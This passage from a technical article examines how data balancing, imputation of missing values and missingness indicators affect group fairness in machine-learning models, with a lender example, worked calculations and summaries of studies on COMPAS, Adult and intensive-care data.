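Full balancing with random parents nearly removed the equal opportunity gap and almost doubled the parity ratio, but it hardly changed the parity difference. The figures imply that positive predictions rose from about 6% to 30% in the disadvantaged group and from 15% to 38% in the other. Both rates rose by similar amounts, so nearly the same difference became smaller as a proportion. Someone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that full balancing had removed most of the disparity.

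Under equal rates, parents near the boundary had a much stronger effect because they change the decisions for borderline applicants. On the Adult dataset they overcorrected, reversing the equal opportunity gap and increasing its size from 0.13 to 0.19. Across the ten datasets, equal rates with parents near the boundary still ranked first for the parity ratio, while equal rates with random parents ranked first for equalised odds. Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues also compared equal rates with targeting, using parents near the boundary for both. In 75 comparisons covering five types of model, equal rates did better than targeting on the parity ratio in 34 and worse in 23, but did better on equal opportunity in only 8 and worse in 39.

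The full balancing variants ranked seventh to ninth of ten for the parity ratio, ahead of only the original data, and no higher than fifth for equalised odds. The targeted variants ranked second to fourth on both fairness measures. Full balancing with random parents had the best balanced accuracy, as expected of a method that gives all cells equal weight, but the original data had the best ordinary accuracy. The best choice varied between datasets. Random parents were sufficient on the Open University data, where the imbalance was mild, while full balancing with weighted parents did well on a small heart disease dataset, despite being the least fair variant overall.

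## How filling missing values can favour one group

Synthetic records can enlarge a small cell, but its real records can still have missing values. In one version of the lender's table, 60 men and 100 women have no recorded income. Many learning algorithms, including logistic regression, need complete rows, so an analyst must either delete these 160 records or estimate an income for each. Either choice can make the data less accurate for one group than for the other, even if the analyst never looks at the sex column.

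### Common methods

- Deletion removes every row that has a gap.
- Mean imputation fills every gap in a column with the average of the observed values, or with the most common category if the column holds text. A group-specific version uses the average of the person's own group.
- Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the few applicants with known incomes who are most similar in the other columns, and averages their incomes.
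- Regression imputation fits a formula that predicts income from the other columns, and applies it to the rows where income is missing.
- Multiple imputation creates several complete copies of the table, each with different plausible values in the gaps. The analyst trains a model on each copy and averages the predictions. A common version, multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), starts with a simple fill and then repeatedly predicts each incomplete column from the others.

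### Why some groups have more gaps

Jeong and colleagues studied a US high school survey of more than 23,000 students at 944 schools. On four of its questions, the rate of missing answers was 3 to 15 percentage points higher among under-represented minority students.

| Question | White and Asian students: missing | Minority students: missing |
|---|---|---|
| Student's identification with mathematics | 4.8% | 7.8% |
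| Student's confidence in mathematics | 14.0% | 20.1% |
| First caregiver's education | 22.8% | 29.8% |
| Second caregiver's education | 35.8% | 51.0% |

Deleting every row without the second caregiver's education would therefore remove half of the minority students. Family circumstances can leave answers missing, and a questionnaire's language or small print can also make it harder for some people to complete.

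*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes three reasons why medical records have more gaps for some groups than for others. Some groups have less access to care and so have fewer tests. Guidelines may also be based on another group's symptoms. For example, women with heart failure more often report fatigue, while men more often report chest pain, so a guideline based on men's symptoms leads to fewer heart scans for women. Finally, doctors may order a test only when they expect an abnormal result. In this last case, whether a result is missing depends on what it would have been, so the observed results are a poor guide to the missing ones.

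*Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, a review of AI in addiction medicine, describes an experiment with an emergency triage model in which racial differences in missing records made predictions worse for the affected groups.

### How one filled value divides the error

Jeong and colleagues measured imputation error in each group as the average squared difference between the filled and true values. They proved a formula for the simplest case, in which gaps occur at random within each group and no other column helps to predict the missing value. The best single value to fill in, the one with the smallest average error, is then the mean of the missing values, p₀m₀ + p₁m₁. Here p is each group's share of the missing values and m is its mean. The difference in error between the groups is

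|(p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)² + Var₀ − Var₁|

where Var is the variance within each group. The gap can therefore come from unequal shares of the missing values combined with different means, or from different variances.

Suppose two groups have mean incomes of 60 and 50, in thousands of dollars, and both have a variance of 100. The first group has 80% of the missing values. If every missing value is filled with the same number, the one that minimises the overall mean squared error is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58. The mean squared error is then (58 − 60)² + 100 = 104 in the first group and (58 − 50)² + 100 = 164 in the second, a gap of 60.

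The second group has fewer missing values but a larger error per missing value, because most of the gaps are in the first group and the best fill for all gaps together therefore lies close to the first group's mean. The error per person is larger in the first group. If each group has 1,000 people, with 400 gaps in the first and 100 in the second, the average error per person is 41.6 in the first group and 16.4 in the second.

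The result also depends on knowing the mean of the missing values. Analysts do not know this, so ordinary mean imputation uses the mean of the observed values instead. With the same group sizes, 600 people in the first group and 900 in the second have known incomes. Their combined average is 54, and filling in that value now gives the first group the larger error.

| Filled value | Error, first group | Error, second group | Gap |
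|---|---|---|---|
| 58, the mean of the missing values | 104 | 164 | 60 |
| 54, the mean of the observed values | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| 60 and 50, each group's own mean | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In this example, group-specific imputation gives both groups their smallest possible error and closes the gap between them. Jeong and colleagues recommend it when group means differ greatly, if using the protected attribute in this way is legal and ethical. When the gap comes mainly from unequal shares of missing values, they suggest collecting more data from the group with more missing values or resampling the table.

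Filling in each group's own mean still leaves unequal errors when the groups' variances differ. If the first group's variance were 160, filling in 58 would give both groups an error of 164. Switching to group means would lower the error to 160 for the first group and 100 for the second, but would create a gap of 60. An analyst who compared only the gaps would choose to fill in 58, even though it gives both groups larger errors.

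In *Fairness-Aware Missing Data Imputation*, Zhang and Long (2022) proved that a gap between groups can remain even when the imputation uses the true distribution of the missing values given the observed ones. They also built FIGAN, a generative adversarial network designed to impute values both accurately and fairly. In their experiments, it produced a significantly smaller gap than existing methods, with competitive accuracy.

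### When a group's own average is worse

Group means work well in the example because the gaps occur at random within each group. Jeanselme and colleagues studied what happens when they do not. For any single filled value, a group's error is

(filled value − mean of the missing values)² + variance of the missing values

Suppose the women who reported their income to the lender average $40,000, and everyone who reported it averages $52,000. If the women whose income is missing actually average $42,000, filling the blanks with the women's mean is off by $2,000 on average, and filling them with the overall mean is off by $10,000. If they actually average $50,000, perhaps because loan officers did not ask applicants who were obviously well paid, the women's mean is off by $10,000 and the overall mean by $2,000. Group-specific imputation is worse whenever the true mean of the missing values is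 closer to the overall mean than to the group's observed mean.

Jeanselme and colleagues express the difference between a group's observed and missing means as ρσ/√(α(1 − α)). Here α is the share of values observed, σ is the standard deviation of all the group's values, and ρ is the correlation between a value and whether it was observed. When ρ is zero, the two means are equal and group means are unbiased, but ρ cannot be determined from the incomplete data. Two populations can produce the same incomplete table and need different imputation methods.

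They tested the effect on predictions in a simulation with a majority of 100,000 people and a minority of 1,000. The task was to detect a medical condition from two features. The condition raised the first feature in the majority and the second in the minority. They then deleted half of the second feature's values in part of the population, filled the gaps and trained a logistic regression. The table shows the AUC for the minority, averaged over 100 runs. Group MICE also uses group membership to predict missing values.

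| Where half of the values are missing | Overall mean | Group mean | MICE | Group MICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the minority | 0.679 | 0.872 | 0.651 | 0.795 |
| Where the first feature is high | 0.785 | 0.753 | 0.815 | 0.804 |
| Where the missing feature itself is high | 0.641 | 0.650 | 0.652 | 0.630 |

Filling missing values with group means helped the minority greatly in the first scenario and harmed it in the second. The AUC for the whole population differed by at most 0.017 between methods in any scenario, so an analyst who checked only that figure would have missed the differences in the minority.

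The simulation's figures for imputation error are less convincing. In the third scenario, Jeanselme and colleagues report that group means raised the minority's error from 0.020 to 0.370. But the deleted values in that scenario are high, and the minority's observed mean is above the overall mean. Under these conditions, group means should be more accurate according to their theorem.

### Imputation in intensive care records

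Jeanselme and colleagues also used 67 laboratory tests from MIMIC III, a dataset of intensive care records, to predict death within a week. The 36,296 patients had all survived their first 24 hours in intensive care. Patients who later died had more test orders than survivors (7.6 against 5.7 on average) but fewer distinct tests (37 against 41), which suggests that missing values were related to how ill patients were.

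A logistic regression ranked the patients, and a hypothetical hospital gave priority care to the 30% with the highest predicted risk. The table shows the share of patients who died but would not have received priority.

| Patients | Overall mean | Group mean | MICE | Group MICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 27% | 46% | 31% | 34% |
| Not Black | 37% | 35% | 37% | 37% |
| Women | 35% | 33% | 38% | 36% |
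| Men | 37% | 39% | 36% | 39% |
| Publicly insured | 34% | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| Privately insured | 44% | 60% | 42% | 51% |

When missing values were filled with overall means, the model missed a smaller share of high-risk Black patients than of other high-risk patients. Group means reversed this, although AUC for the whole population was almost the same (0.745 and 0.744). AUC among Black patients fell only from 0.807 to 0.802, so the model ranked them against one another about equally well with either method. Group means probably lowered their scores relative to other patients' scores, which left more of them below the shared cut-off.

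The estimates for Black patients are uncertain, with standard deviations of seven to eight percentage points. When the model also received columns marking which values were missing, the gap was similar, with means of 22% overall and 46% for the group, but this test used the same patients.

No method was best for every group. Filling missing values with group means was the best method for women and publicly insured patients and the worst for Black and privately insured patients. *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning* also found that the imputation method and the type of model can both significantly affect fairness.

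Jeanselme and colleagues recommend trying several imputation methods and reporting how the fairness results change. If the same gaps in the data will occur when the model is in use, this comparison can help to choose a method. If the hospital expects to collect more complete data, the comparison shows how uncertain the fairness results are. Few researchers explain their choice of method. In a literature review that Jeanselme and colleagues cite, fewer than 10% of machine learning papers on clinical applications stated their assumptions about missing data.

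### Training without the incomplete rows

Deleting incomplete rows avoids invented values but changes who is in the table. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared the parity gap in complete and incomplete rows for two protected attributes in each of three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and a list of *Titanic* passengers. The incomplete rows had the smaller gap in all six cases. For race in Adult, the gap was 0.036 in incomplete rows and 0.104 in complete ones. For sex in COMPAS, the gap was 0.024 in incomplete rows and 0.119 in complete ones, but the COMPAS figures for incomplete rows come from only 314 people.

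A decision tree trained only on the incomplete COMPAS rows had almost no gap between men and women, but its accuracy was 55%, the same as predicting "no crime" for everyone, so training on incomplete rows does not necessarily give a better model. Training on all rows instead of only the complete ones narrowed the gap in four of the six cases, but by very little. In Adult, the gap between men and women fell from 0.189 to 0.187.

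Martínez-Plumed and colleagues then compared deletion with mean imputation for six types of model, testing all of them on data with the gaps filled. Imputation generally improved accuracy, but its effect on the parity gap varied between models and datasets, so it did not reliably make models fairer. The results still favour imputation over deletion on these datasets, because in five of the six cases all the best combinations of accuracy and parity came from models trained on imputed data.

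### Judging fairness from complete rows

Deleting incomplete rows can also distort measurements of a finished model's fairness. Suppose the lender's model makes errors for 10% of women in regular employment and 40% of self-employed women, with 200 women in each category. Its error rate for all women is 25%. If the lender recorded the incomes of all the employed women but only half of the self-employed ones, the complete rows contain 200 employed and 100 self-employed women, and the error rate among them is 20%. If the rate for men is also 20%, the model looks equally accurate for both sexes when the real gap is five percentage points.

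Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, correct such estimates by weighting each complete row in inverse proportion to its chance of being complete. In the example, each self-employed woman in the complete rows counts twice, which restores the error rate of 25%. They proved that, with high probability, the error in the estimated gap is at most

d₀ + d₁ + sampling error

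Here d₀ and d₁ measure how much the weighted complete rows in each group differ from the whole group, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the right weights, both are zero. The sampling error then shrinks at a rate of about √(log n / n), where n is the number of complete rows in the smaller group.

The right weights are easy to find only in some cases. If gaps are completely random, every row can have the same weight. If they depend on recorded columns, such as type of employment, a model can estimate the weights. If mainly self-employed women with low incomes left the field blank, the table would not contain enough information to estimate the weights reliably. Zhang and Long warn that weights from a wrong model can be worse than no weights.

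### When whole applicants are missing

Past decisions can keep some people out of a dataset entirely, leaving no row to impute. A lender can learn about repayment only from applicants who received a loan, but its model will be used on everyone who applies. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) uses causal graphs to work out what can still be learned from such data. The graphs include the past decision as a variable that determines whether a person's record appears.

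If an algorithm made past loan decisions using only recorded features, applicants with the same features had the same chance of approval, whether or not they would repay. In the simplest causal graph, the data can then show how likely people with given features are to repay, provided that some of them received loans. If loan officers also relied on an unrecorded impression that was related to repayment, even this probability may be impossible to recover. In both cases, the loan data cannot show how common each set of features is among all applicants, so approval and error rates calculated from past borrowers are unreliable for the whole population, however large the dataset.

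To test the effect in practice, Goel and colleagues deleted the training records that a logistic regression considered least likely to have a favourable outcome. They left the test data complete and applied Kamiran and Calders' reweighting. The table shows the size of the gap on the test data, ignoring its direction.

| Dataset | Gap | All training records | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Demographic parity | 0.071 | 0.241 |
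| Adult | Equal opportunity | 0.029 | 0.133 |
| COMPAS | Demographic parity | 0.119 | 0.234 |
| COMPAS | Equal opportunity | 0.011 | 0.227 |

Reweighting balanced the remaining records, but those records no longer represented the people in the test data. A lender can avoid part of this problem by keeping the features of applicants it refuses, though it still won't know whether they would have repaid.

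### When the protected attribute is missing

An analyst must know each person's group to measure parity gaps, use group means or reweight the data. If the lender does not record sex, the analyst can infer it from proxies such as first names, but errors distort the measured gap.

Suppose the inference is wrong for 10% of the 600 men and 10% of the 400 women, whether or not the lender approved them. The 580 people labelled as men then include 280 approved applicants, and the 420 labelled as women include 120. The measured approval rates are 48% and 29%, a gap of about 0.20, while the true gap is 0.25. Reweighting these inferred groups would reduce the measured gap to zero but leave a gap of about 0.10 between actual men and women.

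The distortion can be much larger if the mistakes are related to the outcome. With the same number of mistakes, the measured gap would be 0.44 if all the mislabelled women were approved and all the mislabelled men refused. It would be 0.03 if all those women were refused and all those men approved. Knowing that the inference is 90% accurate is therefore not enough to correct the gap.

An alternative is to calculate the range of gaps that the available information allows. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) combines separate datasets that each contain some of the necessary columns, then calculates the fairness measure across all the joint distributions consistent with them. In simulations and experiments with real data, the method gave meaningful limits and reliable estimates of the true value.

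For example, the lender might know how many people it approved in each of two districts and use census data to estimate how many applicants in each district are women.

| | Applicants | Women | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 580 | 20 | 290 |
| District B | 420 | 380 | 110 |

In district A, between none and all of the 20 women could have been approved. District B has only 40 men, so at least 70 of its 110 approvals went to women. In total, between 70 and 130 women were therefore approved, so the gap in approval rates is between 0.125 and 0.375 in men's favour. This range includes the true gap of 0.25, and because all of it favours men, we can conclude that men had the higher approval rate without guessing anyone's sex.

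Bounds are less informative when the proxy is weak. If each district had 500 applicants, with 100 women and 300 approvals in A and 300 women and 100 approvals in B, the gap could be anything from 0.67 in men's favour to 0.17 in women's. The bounds also depend on the census shares matching the shares among applicants. If women in district B are less likely than men to seek a loan, the true gap could lie outside the calculated range.

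## Impute first, or let the model see what is missing?

A lender with uneven gaps in its table could fill every blank as well as possible and then apply any of the fairness methods described so far. Researchers call this impute-then-classify. It is convenient because most fairness methods need complete tables, and the analyst can combine any imputation method with any of them. The opposing view is that imputation erases information that a blank can carry about a person. Heavy drinkers often skip questions about alcohol, so filling the blank with a typical answer removes a sign that the person may drink heavily. Other blanks have no true value to fill in. A patient who reports no illness skips the question about how quickly treatment came, and the US National Cancer Institute advises against imputing such answers.

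Missing values in real tables tend to follow patterns. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, took more than 1,100 incomplete columns from 398 public census tables and tried to predict from the other columns which values were missing. The F1 score exceeded 0.9 for 91% of the columns, although such scores are easy to reach when a column is mostly empty. This does not settle whether to impute first, because if the other columns predict which values are missing, a flexible model can learn the pattern from them, and imputation destroys little information.

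### When a blank predicts the outcome

In *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, Feng, Calmon and Wang proved that imputation can reduce accuracy in a way no later step can reverse. Their proof uses a table with a single feature, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question about drinking. The label is 1 for people with an alcohol problem, all of whom leave the question blank.

| | Yes | No | Blank |
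|---|---|---|---|
| Men, label 0 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Men, label 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Women, label 0 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Women, label 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A model that predicts 1 for a blank and 0 for any answer is right about all 200 people and satisfies equalised odds. If the analyst fills the blanks with "yes", 120 people have that answer, but only 40 of them have the label 1. Predicting 1 for all 120 would produce 80 false positives, so the most accurate model predicts 0 for everyone and is right about 80% of people. Filling the blanks with "no" gives the same result.

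The model trained on imputed data still satisfies equalised odds, because it misses all 30 men and all 10 women with an alcohol problem. The loss is therefore in accuracy, and it would be just as large without any fairness requirement.

The general theorem uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a value is missing reduces uncertainty about the label. If M marks the blanks and a share a of people have the label 1, then in tables of this kind

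I(M; Y) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a)

For every a below 1/3, there is a table, with mutual information determined by a, in which imputation lowers the best achievable accuracy by at least a. When a = 0.1, the mutual information is 0.47 bits and the loss is at least 10 percentage points. When a = 0.2, the mutual information is 0.72 bits and the loss is at least 20 points. Using more training data or a different model does not recover this loss.

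The theorem shows only that such tables exist. Other tables with informative gaps may lose less, for example because they have more columns and the other answers reveal part of what the blank revealed. The proof also assumes that the analyst fills the blanks with ordinary values. A special code such as "not answered" would preserve the information, because the model could treat it as a third answer.

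### Filling gaps differently in training and in use

A fair model trained on imputed data can become unfair if its users fill in missing values differently than its developers did. Jeong and colleagues point out that developers may not disclose how they imputed missing values, sometimes for privacy reasons, since even a column's average can leak information about the people in it. Users then have to estimate the average from their own data.

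Suppose the lender's model approves incomes of at least $50,000. The developer filled blanks with $52,000, but a branch office fills them with $48,000, so the model refuses every applicant with a blank, where before it approved them all. If 80% of these applicants deserve approval, the error rate among them rises from 20% to 80%. Suppose the error rate for everyone else stays at 20%. Because 10% of men and 25% of women have blanks, the overall error rate rises from 20% for both groups in training to 26% for men and 35% for women at the branch, a gap of nine percentage points.

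Jeong and colleagues proved a limit on this effect for gaps that are random within each group:

gap in use ≤ gap in training + K(p₀d₀ + p₁d₁)

The gap is the difference between the groups' average losses, such as their error rates, and K is the largest possible loss for one person, which is 1 for an error rate. For each group, p is the share of people with a missing value, and d measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much those people's filled records, including their labels, differ between training and use. In the example, both d terms are 1, so the limit is 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, far above the actual gap of 0.09. Jeong and colleagues constructed an extreme case that reaches the limit, but a mismatch can also leave the gap unchanged or narrow it. Developers can avoid the mismatch by supplying the imputation rule with the model.

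### No imputation method is safe for every model

Jeong and colleagues also proved that no imputation method is safe for every class of models on every dataset. They count a method as safe for a class if, after imputation, the class contains at least one model with an error of at most δ and a gap below ε. The result holds when δ and ε are below one half.

Their proof is essentially the following example. All women have short careers and label 1, all men have long careers and label 0, and every income is missing. One class of models approves anyone whose career exceeds a chosen length. Such a model approves either everyone, which is wrong for all the men, or only the men, which is wrong for everybody. A second class approves anyone whose income exceeds a chosen amount. This class contains a perfect model if the analyst fills in high incomes for people with short careers and low incomes for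 the rest.

This rules out a universal guarantee but little else. Models in the first class do not use income, so they fail however the analyst imputes it, and they would fail on complete data too. The example therefore does not show that two types of model need conflicting imputations, or that imputation caused the failure. The theorem also does not rule out a method that is safe for all common models on a particular dataset, or for one type of model on most datasets.

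The experiments in the same paper give better evidence that analysts should choose the imputation and the fairness method together. On COMPAS, a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits differences in error rates did much better after mean imputation than after nearest-neighbour imputation, but on Adult it did slightly better after nearest-neighbour. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had already thought it "quite unlikely" that one imputation method would work well with every model and every bias mitigation method.

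### Adding the gaps as features

Feng and colleagues developed several ways to keep the information about which values are missing while still using existing fairness methods. The simplest is to add a missingness indicator for each original column and replace the blanks with zero. The indicator is 1 where the value is missing and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a linear model gives income a weight of 0.02 per thousand dollars and the income indicator a weight of 0.8. A blank then adds as much to the score as an income of $40,000. The model has in effect learned a fill value that improves its predictions, even if that value is a poor guess at the missing income.

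An indicator can only raise or lower the score by a fixed amount. But when income is blank, debts may deserve more weight than usual. Affinely adaptive classification allows this by adding products of the indicators and the other features, so that each weight can change when another value is missing. These products add many columns to the table. Missing pattern clustering divides people according to which of their values are missing, then trains a separate fair model for each cluster. It makes a split only if this reduces the total prediction error and leaves enough records from each group on both sides.

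For other types of model, Feng and colleagues built an ensemble called FairMissBag:

1. Draw records at random from each cell, with replacement, until the sample has as many records from that cell as the original table.
2. Add missingness indicators and impute the gaps in this sample.
3. Train a model on the sample with any fairness method.
4. Repeat these steps, 10 or 20 times in the experiments. For each new person, use one of the models at random or average their scores.

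If every model keeps the equalised odds gap below some limit, a random choice among them does too. Unlike Kamiran and Calders' resampling, the procedure preserves any relationship between group and outcome. Feng and colleagues prefer this when, for example, a disease really is more common in one group.

### How much the indicators help

Feng and colleagues tested the linear methods on COMPAS and on a reconstructed version of Adult, after deleting values in three ways. When the deletions were random or depended only on recorded columns, the new methods did about as well as imputation. When the deletions depended on the outcome, indicators and affinely adaptive classification did clearly better, mainly in accuracy. The design made this likely, because in that version of COMPAS the number of prior convictions was missing for 40% of reoffenders and 10% of other defendants, so a missing value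 quadrupled the odds that a defendant was a reoffender.

The high school survey is more informative because its missing values occurred naturally. The task is to predict whether a student scored in the top half on a mathematics test. With FairProjection, a fairness method that adjusts a model's scores, all three linear methods beat imputation. With Zafar and colleagues' method, missing-value indicators helped marginally, while affinely adaptive classification gave the highest accuracy but a larger gap between groups. FairMissBag improved both fairness and accuracy for two of three fairness methods, though only with some types of imputation. For the third, it mostly increased accuracy but widened the gap.

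The more complex linear methods rarely beat plain indicators by much. The exception was a synthetic dataset in which one feature predicted opposite outcomes depending on whether another feature was missing. Clustering was almost perfectly accurate on this dataset. Indicators cannot reverse a feature's weight, so they did no better than imputation with FairProjection. Feng and colleagues advise using held-out data to choose between the methods.

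### Trees that branch on missing values

A decision tree can use missing values without extra columns. In Jeong and colleagues' Fair MIP Forest, each branching point has a feature, a threshold and a direction for people whose value is missing. A tree might send applicants with incomes up to $40,000 to the left, along with everyone whose income is missing. It can also separate missing values from all recorded ones.

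Most tree algorithms choose one branching point at a time. Fair MIP Forest instead treats the whole tree as a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, and minimises

error + λ × gap between groups

The gap can be a difference in accuracy, false positive rates or false negative rates, or a measure of violations of equalised odds. Finding the best tree could take hours, so the solver stops after 60 seconds. The method trains 30 such trees on different small samples, which takes about half an hour, and predicts by majority vote.

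Jeong and colleagues compared the forest with three fairness methods applied after mean or nearest-neighbour imputation. These were Zafar and colleagues' method, threshold adjustment, and an algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues that searches for the most accurate model within a fairness limit.

| Dataset | Gap measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | False negative rate | Fair MIP Forest was more accurate than every rival at the same gap |
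| Adult | False positive rate | Fair MIP Forest tied with Agarwal's method after mean imputation |
| High school survey | False negative rate | Fair MIP Forest was more accurate at larger gaps, but Agarwal's method reached a smaller gap, close to 0.01 |

On the only dataset with naturally missing values, a school that wanted the smallest possible fairness gap would therefore have done better to impute first. The forest's advantage on COMPAS could also come from any of several differences. It optimises and combines its trees differently from the methods it was compared with, it handles missing values differently, and none of the other methods received missingness indicators.

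### A benchmark of 15 ways to handle gaps

The largest test gives the modular view some support. In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2024) compared 15 techniques, from deletion to deep generative models, on seven datasets with six types of model. They tested 29,736 combinations of data, technique and model. To create the gaps, they removed values from complete tables in socially plausible ways. In one version of a diabetes dataset, for example, they left family history blank for 20% of women and 10% of men.

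Models trained on imputed data mostly had the same equal opportunity gap as a model trained on the complete data, regardless of the size of that gap or why values were missing. The exception was BoostClean, which repairs the data and trains the model jointly. The table shows approximate differences in true positive rates (the disadvantaged group's rate minus the other group's), so a negative number means that the model finds a smaller share of the disadvantaged group's positive cases.

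| Dataset | Complete data | BoostClean |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.10 | 0 |
| Bank marketing | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Law school | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Heart disease | 0.01 | −0.02 |

BoostClean narrowed the two largest gaps, but its F1 score on the income data was 0.08 lower than that of other techniques. It also uses its own type of model, so its handling of missing values may explain little of the change in fairness.

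Imputing values accurately, or equally well for both groups, did not guarantee a fair model. On the German Credit data, five techniques differed widely in how evenly they reproduced the two groups' values, yet all led to an equal opportunity gap of about 0.02. On the diabetes data, four techniques reproduced both groups' values almost equally well, but the resulting gaps ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. These results weaken the case for imputers that aim for equal imputation errors, such as Zhang and Long's FIGAN.

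The reassuring results held only when the training and test data had the same pattern of missing values. When the share or cause of missing values differed, the fairness of random forests on the diabetes data changed inconsistently. Imputation with missForest, one of the most accurate techniques, preserved the original fairness gap in some of these tests and widened it in others. Some of this variation may be noise, since the dataset has only 952 people, with about a third in the test set.

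The benchmark did not combine imputation with fairness methods, as Arif Khan and colleagues acknowledge. Its results suggest that imputation rarely makes an ordinary model less fair, but they can't show whether imputing first limits what a fairness method can achieve, the question Feng and colleagues' theorem addresses.

### Imputers that leave some gaps unfilled

Another compromise is to fill only the gaps that hide a real value. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Impute*, built a diffusion model for this, called Diff-Joint. It begins by filling every gap at random and then repeats two steps:

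1. Train the diffusion model on the filled table, together with a record of which gaps currently count as meaningful.
2. Draw several possible values for each gap. If they agree, fill the gap with their average or most common value. If they vary widely, or if most of the draws mark the gap as meaningful, leave it blank.

Diff-Joint is based on the idea that the rest of a record usually narrows down a value that exists, but not one that never existed. On emergency department records with 10% ordinary gaps, it restored the correct entry, including a correct blank, in 72% of cases, compared with 64% for the best alternative. With 40% ordinary gaps, it restored 70%, compared with 74% for missForest. These comparisons favor Diff-Joint because the alternatives fill every gap, so they necessarily get the meaningful ones wrong, where no value ever existed. On synthetic data with 40% ordinary gaps,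 more than half of the gaps Diff-Joint marked as meaningful were ordinary.

None of the evaluation criteria compares groups, so the effect on fairness is unknown. Diff-Joint could leave more gaps unfilled for a group with few records, even where a value exists but is missing from the data. This is because a model usually predicts such a group's values less confidently, and Diff-Joint treats low confidence as a sign that no value exists.

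Other work on missing values also pays little attention to groups. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026) covers methods from simple averages to large language models. It lists privacy and universal pretrained imputers among the open challenges but has no section on fairness between groups. *Imputation-free Learning of Tabular Data with Missing Values using Incremental Feature Partitions* (2025) presents a transformer (a type of neural network) that needs no imputation. It warns that users could still reinforce biases in the original data or overlook why values are missing.

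Wang and Singh's method does aim at fairness. According to *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025), it extends Calmon and colleagues' repair to tables with missing values by reweighting the records. Incomplete records receive less weight. This could backfire for the lender, because it would reduce the influence of 25% of the women but only 10% of the men.

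### When a gap reveals the group

The main objection to using missingness as a feature is that it can reveal group membership. Women are 40% of the lender's applicants but 100 of the 160 whose income is blank. If the lender deletes the sex column but adds an indicator for missing income, the model can still partly infer sex. In Jeong and colleagues' version of the Adult dataset, a deleted marital status always belongs to a man, because they deleted it for 40% of men and no women. Arif Khan and colleagues describe job applicants with disabilities who leave a question about disability blank, so that the blank becomes "a proxy for disadvantage". A model that learned to reject such applicants would penalise them for trying to avoid discrimination.

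A fairness constraint applies to the model's decisions, whichever column influences them. Feng and colleagues add the missing-value indicators before they apply the fairness method, so the method can limit the difference in error rates even if a blank reveals someone's sex. Imputation does not reliably hide the blank. If an analyst fills in the same income, such as $51,870, for all 160 applicants, a decision tree can single out that value.

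This reply works only with a constraint. In Jeanselme and colleagues' hospital test, which had no constraint, adding indicators left the gap between Black patients and others about as large as before. A group constraint also does little for individuals. An applicant who forgot to fill in a field gets the same treatment as one who hid a low income, and Feng and colleagues warn that people may hide unfavourable values if leaving a field blank gets them a better score. The meaning of a blank can also change after training. If the lender's officers stop asking well-paid applicants for their income, a blank becomes a good sign, but the model will keep treating it as a bad one until someone retrains it.

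## Leaving the records as they are, and whether recorded labels are the truth

The repairs described so far, from relabelling to imputation, replace or supplement an organisation's records with an analyst's estimates. Critics object to this even when the estimates are reasonable. They think a table should record what happened, and an organisation that wants fairer decisions should make the correction in its decision rule, where other people can see and contest it.

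### The case for unaltered records

Suppose a regulator suspects the lender of discriminating against women. In the original table, it finds approval rates of 50% for men and 25% for women. After Kamiran and Calders' relabelling, it finds 40% for both, and 120 applicants have a recorded decision they never received. The regulator can no longer see the gap or identify the women the lender may have wronged. If the lender had kept its records and used separate cut-offs, such as 0.5 for men and 0.35 for women, the correction would be two numbers that an applicant or a court could challenge.

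Synthetic records also depend on assumptions that the real records cannot confirm. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) discusses a hiring algorithm that Amazon trained on past résumés, most of them from men. The algorithm marked down résumés that revealed the applicant was a woman. To balance the data with synthetic women, Amazon would have had to assume how many women it had unfairly passed over, and whether successful women would resemble the people it had hired before. If such assumptions are wrong, the larger dataset can be less accurate than the original. It can also look more reliable than it is, because synthetic records smooth away the noise that is visible in results based on a few real records. Cofone and colleagues want organisations to disclose these assumptions and the origin of the data.

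These arguments support keeping the original table, but they don't prove that a lender should train on it. The lender could archive the real records and publish a clearly marked repaired version alongside them. Reweighting partly addresses the critics' concerns, since it leaves every record intact and puts the correction in a separate column. It is also unclear what the labels record. If the lender refused a woman a loan, a label of 0 is correct as a record of that decision, but it may be wrong about whether she would have repaid.

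### Diversity-washing

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, accuse some users of synthetic data of diversity-washing, or responding superficially to valid criticism of a dataset's make-up. Their examples include FaceSynthetics, a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 artificial people derived from scans of 511 real faces. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and even fewer were of Black women. Software can vary the hair, expression and clothing, but every synthetic Black man is a variation on those 30 scans. One of them also used a commercial tool to generate faces of random race. The result had equal numbers of men and women, but the tool had no options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women.

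The lender could face the same charge. If it generated 200 approved women from its 100 real ones, it could announce that women made up half its data. Recruiting more real women would add new information and give those women a chance to refuse. Whitney and Norman point out that consent gives regulators leverage, because the US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on deceptively collected data. Synthetic copies make it harder to trace whose data a model used.

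Whitney and Norman give no figures on how well models trained on FaceSynthetics recognise Black women, so their evidence establishes a risk but not how large it is. They don't reject synthetic data altogether. Collecting more real data can expose marginalised people to surveillance, and one remedy they propose is for the affected communities to create the synthetic records themselves.

### Legal conditions in the EU and the US

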